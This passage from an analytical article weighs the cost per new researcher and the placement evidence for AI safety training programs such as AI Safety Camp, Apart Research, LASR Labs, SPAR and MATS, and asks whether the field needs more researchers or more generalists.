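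The formula also leaves out the participants' time. If 100 participants each spend 140 hours, they spend 14,000 hours in total. If 5 to 10% of them then join the field, that is 1,400 to 2,800 hours per new researcher. At $20 an hour, this time is worth $28,000 to $56,000, which is more than donors pay per new researcher in the middle range. Some of this time produces useful research, and participants presumably learn from it even if they end up in another field.

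Still, getting someone into the field costs little compared with employing them afterwards. Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's records that a grant-maker pays about $80,000 a year for a safety researcher, and $53,000 for a year in which someone is learning the skills. Five years of research at $80,000 would cost $400,000, and the camp's middle range would add only 3 to 8% to that. Holton and Yagudin tentatively concluded that creating a researcher was slightly better than funding a typical existing project. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that this was a false choice, because funders can't pay for good independent researchers unless somebody trains them first.

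The value of a new researcher is even less certain than the cost. In the discussion of the assessment, Holton assumed that each one costs $30,000 and does ten years of research, which gives 333 years of research per $1 million. A reader pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, whose framework Holton was trying to match, discounts future research by 20% a year and counts a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton revised the estimate to about 75 years. A three-year delay before the person starts would roughly halve that.

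### How good is the 5 to 10% estimate?

Holton and Yagudin had no control group, and they acknowledged that people who joined the camp were already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it. In place of a comparison, they excluded participants with research experience. This filter can be wrong in both directions, because it excludes a machine learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to work on safety and includes a beginner who would otherwise have joined a different program a few months later.

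Publications are also a rough way to identify researchers. The count leaves out engineers at companies that publish little, but includes people who wrote one paper on AI and then left. It may also miss some participants in the sixth camp, who had only about two years to publish before the assessment came out. The assessment does not cover the quality of anyone's research, which was considered too difficult to judge, but it recommends this as a next step. This is a serious gap for a funder, because a few excellent researchers could justify the whole budget, while eight mediocre ones might not.

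One reader argued that the camps differed too much in format and leadership for a single estimate to cover them all. Holton replied that this was why the main estimate used only the three online editions. The camp has since moved to project leads and grown several times larger, so it is unclear whether the 5 to 10% estimate still holds.

The assessment's independence is open to question because both of Arb's directors had been participants in the camp, and the organizers could comment on the text before publication. One director, Gavin Leech, was also among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. The assessment gives the number of such respondents as four in one place and five in another. However, Holton investigated independently, and the assessment includes the raw counts and the unflattering 1.6%, so anyone can redo the calculation. Thomas-Walters found that no other program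 in the audit had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp had an unusual incentive to do so because its fundraising was going badly.

The estimate also leaves out some benefits. Kidd said that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, and that training people to lead research projects is valuable too. Holton answered that they had treated effects they could not measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative. These omissions are a fair reason to think the estimate is too low, but they may not offset the error from the missing control group, since nobody knows which error is larger.

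### Placement claims at the other programs

Apart Research reported in November 2025 that it spent an average of about $1,000 per Studio participant and about $5,000 per fellow, not counting donated computing worth at least as much. It counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations. If all 30 people were among its 105 fellows, the fellowship cost about $17,500 per placement.

The earlier stages add to the cost. About 40% of Studio participants continue, so each fellow requires 2.5 Studio places, or $2,500. A sprint for 300 people costs $12,500, or about $42 per person, so the 48 sprint participants per fellow add about $2,000. The whole route costs about $9,500 per fellow and $33,000 per placement. If half of the people placed would have found such jobs anyway, the cost per counterfactual placement doubles to about $67,000. These figures are rough because many early fellows never went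 through the Studio and some placements may have come directly from a sprint. Sami Jawhar, for instance, joined the evaluation group METR largely because of a hackathon project.

Apart's alumni also illustrate two kinds of benefit. Philip Quirke, the former IT worker, might well not have become a researcher without Apart. Luke Marks, who led the study of learned feedback patterns, estimated that the fellowship had saved him a year and a half to two years. Counting only new researchers would give Apart no credit for Marks, although the extra time a good researcher gains is also valuable.

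LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its call for winter 2027 lists employers for some of them, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the EU's AI Act office. Thomas-Walters found the 90% figure only in recruitment posts, and LASR has not published an impact report showing how many people the figure is based on or how much time had passed since they took part.

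LASR also recruits people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, so many of them would probably have found a way in. Using only the £15,000 stipend, each added researcher costs

$$\frac{£15{,}000}{0.9 - p_0}$$

The cost per added researcher is £37,500 if half of the participants would have entered the field anyway, and £150,000 if 80% would have. Staff, office space and flights cost extra. LASR may still be a good investment if its participants do better research or start sooner, but the 90% figure is not evidence of either.

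In 2026, Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. These programs include SPAR, support for university groups and a workshop series, and there is no separate figure for SPAR. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each person by hand. The search may have missed people, and Kairos calls the total conservative. Kairos believes that a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its programs, based on surveys before and after the programs and because many of the people had not taken part in any other organization's program. It acknowledges that this is harder to be sure about than the jobs.

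Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has since given Kairos $50 million for two years. To match the camp's middle range for cost per added researcher, Kairos would need to add roughly 1,700 to 4,200 researchers with that money. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kairos will also spend the money on an incubator, workshops and staff who are not meant to produce researchers. Thomas-Walters thinks there should be better public evidence for grants of this size. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees.

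### From SPAR and the camp to MATS

A part-time program can also help people get into a more selective one. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and past fellows at nine programs, including MATS and Apart, and recorded which other programs they had attended.

| Programs | Direct links |
|---|---|
| SPAR and MATS | 13 |
| AI Safety Camp and MATS | 9 |
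| ARENA and MATS | 7 |
| SPAR and Apart | 5 |

A direct link means someone went from one program to the other, in either direction. Most people probably went from the part-time program to MATS, since 33 of the 218 MATS fellows had done another program before and only 15 did one after. If all 13 people with a SPAR link had been at SPAR first, they would make up 6% of the MATS fellows in the data. Clay thinks people are less likely to list less selective programs on LinkedIn, so the true share could be higher.

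Some people have gone from SPAR or the camp to MATS, but we can't tell from the links whether either program helped them get in. MATS may have accepted people who were already good enough before they took part. The number of links also doesn't give a participant's chances of getting in, because Clay did not count the SPAR participants who applied to MATS and failed, or those who never applied.

One camp alumnus wrote in the discussion of the Arb assessment that, just after leaving his job, he spent four months learning and working on his camp project, then attended MATS twice. When he commented, he had been doing independent research for about a year. The camp probably paid a small share of what it cost for him to become a researcher, since MATS and his later funders paid the rest.

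When someone attends several programs, each can take credit for that person's later work. AI Safety Camp counts two founders of Apollo Research among its alumni, while Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Both programs may have been necessary, but then adding together the researchers each one brought into the field would count some people twice. A funder who supports both should compare their combined cost with their combined result.

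Clay also estimated that around 80% of fellows were still working in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools, and warned that it was rough. The profiles cover perhaps a third to half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suspects that the true share is lower, especially for short or remote programs. SPAR and AI Safety Camp were not among the nine programs whose alumni Clay set out to collect, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how many of their participants stay.

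### Following up the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing participants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out. Selection is noisy enough that the two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the program. After 18 months, a program could check who works full-time on safety without a survey, often from public profiles. It would first need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

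If 20% of those who got in became researchers, compared with 10% of those who missed the cutoff, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LASR has 12 to 16 participants per cohort, so a study there would need more than 12 cohorts. SPAR is large enough, since Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. But SPAR's mentors choose separately, so there is no single cutoff. A study of SPAR could instead compare people whom mentors accepted after an interview with those they interviewed and turned down.

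A reader with experience at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that comparing applicants near the cutoff would miss a cohort's three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a program. Either could be right, but the comparison would still help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, since those would go to people near the cutoff.

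### Does the field need more researchers?

All these calculations assume that another researcher is worth having. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that the field's most severe shortage was of generalists, meaning people who run programs, manage operations, found organizations or support senior leaders. They expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with about 300 in programs for other roles. They said a research job opening attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while openings for other roles often attract five or fewer.

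Kairos and Constellation gave these numbers when announcing a program for generalists, and based them on their own experience and conversations with other organizations. But if the numbers are even roughly right, they weaken the case for training more junior researchers. When 30 qualified people compete for one post, another good applicant mostly changes who gets it, and the field gains only the difference between that person and the runner-up. Kairos and Constellation also see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%, and think AI may automate research sooner than most other safety work.

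Holton and Yagudin raised a similar doubt in 2024. They wrote that more researchers will not help if what the field lacks is money. They noted that many research questions had nobody funded to work on them, which could reflect a shortage of either researchers or money.

New organizations are the best counterargument, because founders create jobs instead of competing for them. AI Safety Camp counts 10 organizations founded by its alumni, along with 43 jobs in AI safety. By the time of the Arb assessment, projects that continued after the camp had raised about $600,000 in outside grants, with a median of $20,000 in initial funding. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other safety projects, but a program whose alumni occasionally found an organization like Apollo Research can be worthwhile even if most participants only add to the competition for jobs.

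Senior mentors are still scarce, and research managers are particularly hard to find, according to Żurek. Training more newcomers worsens the shortage at first, though some will later become mentors. The camp may help them get there sooner by letting people with little experience lead a team. Kidd, who considers the shortage of good research leads the field's main bottleneck, said that several MATS alumni credited the camp and SPAR with helping them become good research leads. Żurek also notes that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which supports Apart's use of managers from other fields.

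Kairos has shifted toward generalists but is still expanding SPAR. It plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, and to put less effort into keeping costs per participant low. It defends the growth partly by saying it now expects the most promising people in its programs to have an impact within about five to nine months, down from one to three years. One reason for the shorter estimate is that more of them drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and they are the ones who lose out if they don't then find a job.

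Data from employers could help settle the disagreement. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long vacancies stay open, how often organizations readvertise them and how many people apply per hire, and asking managers why searches fail. If junior research posts fill quickly with strong candidates while senior and operational posts stay empty, adding new researchers is poor value even at a low cost per person.
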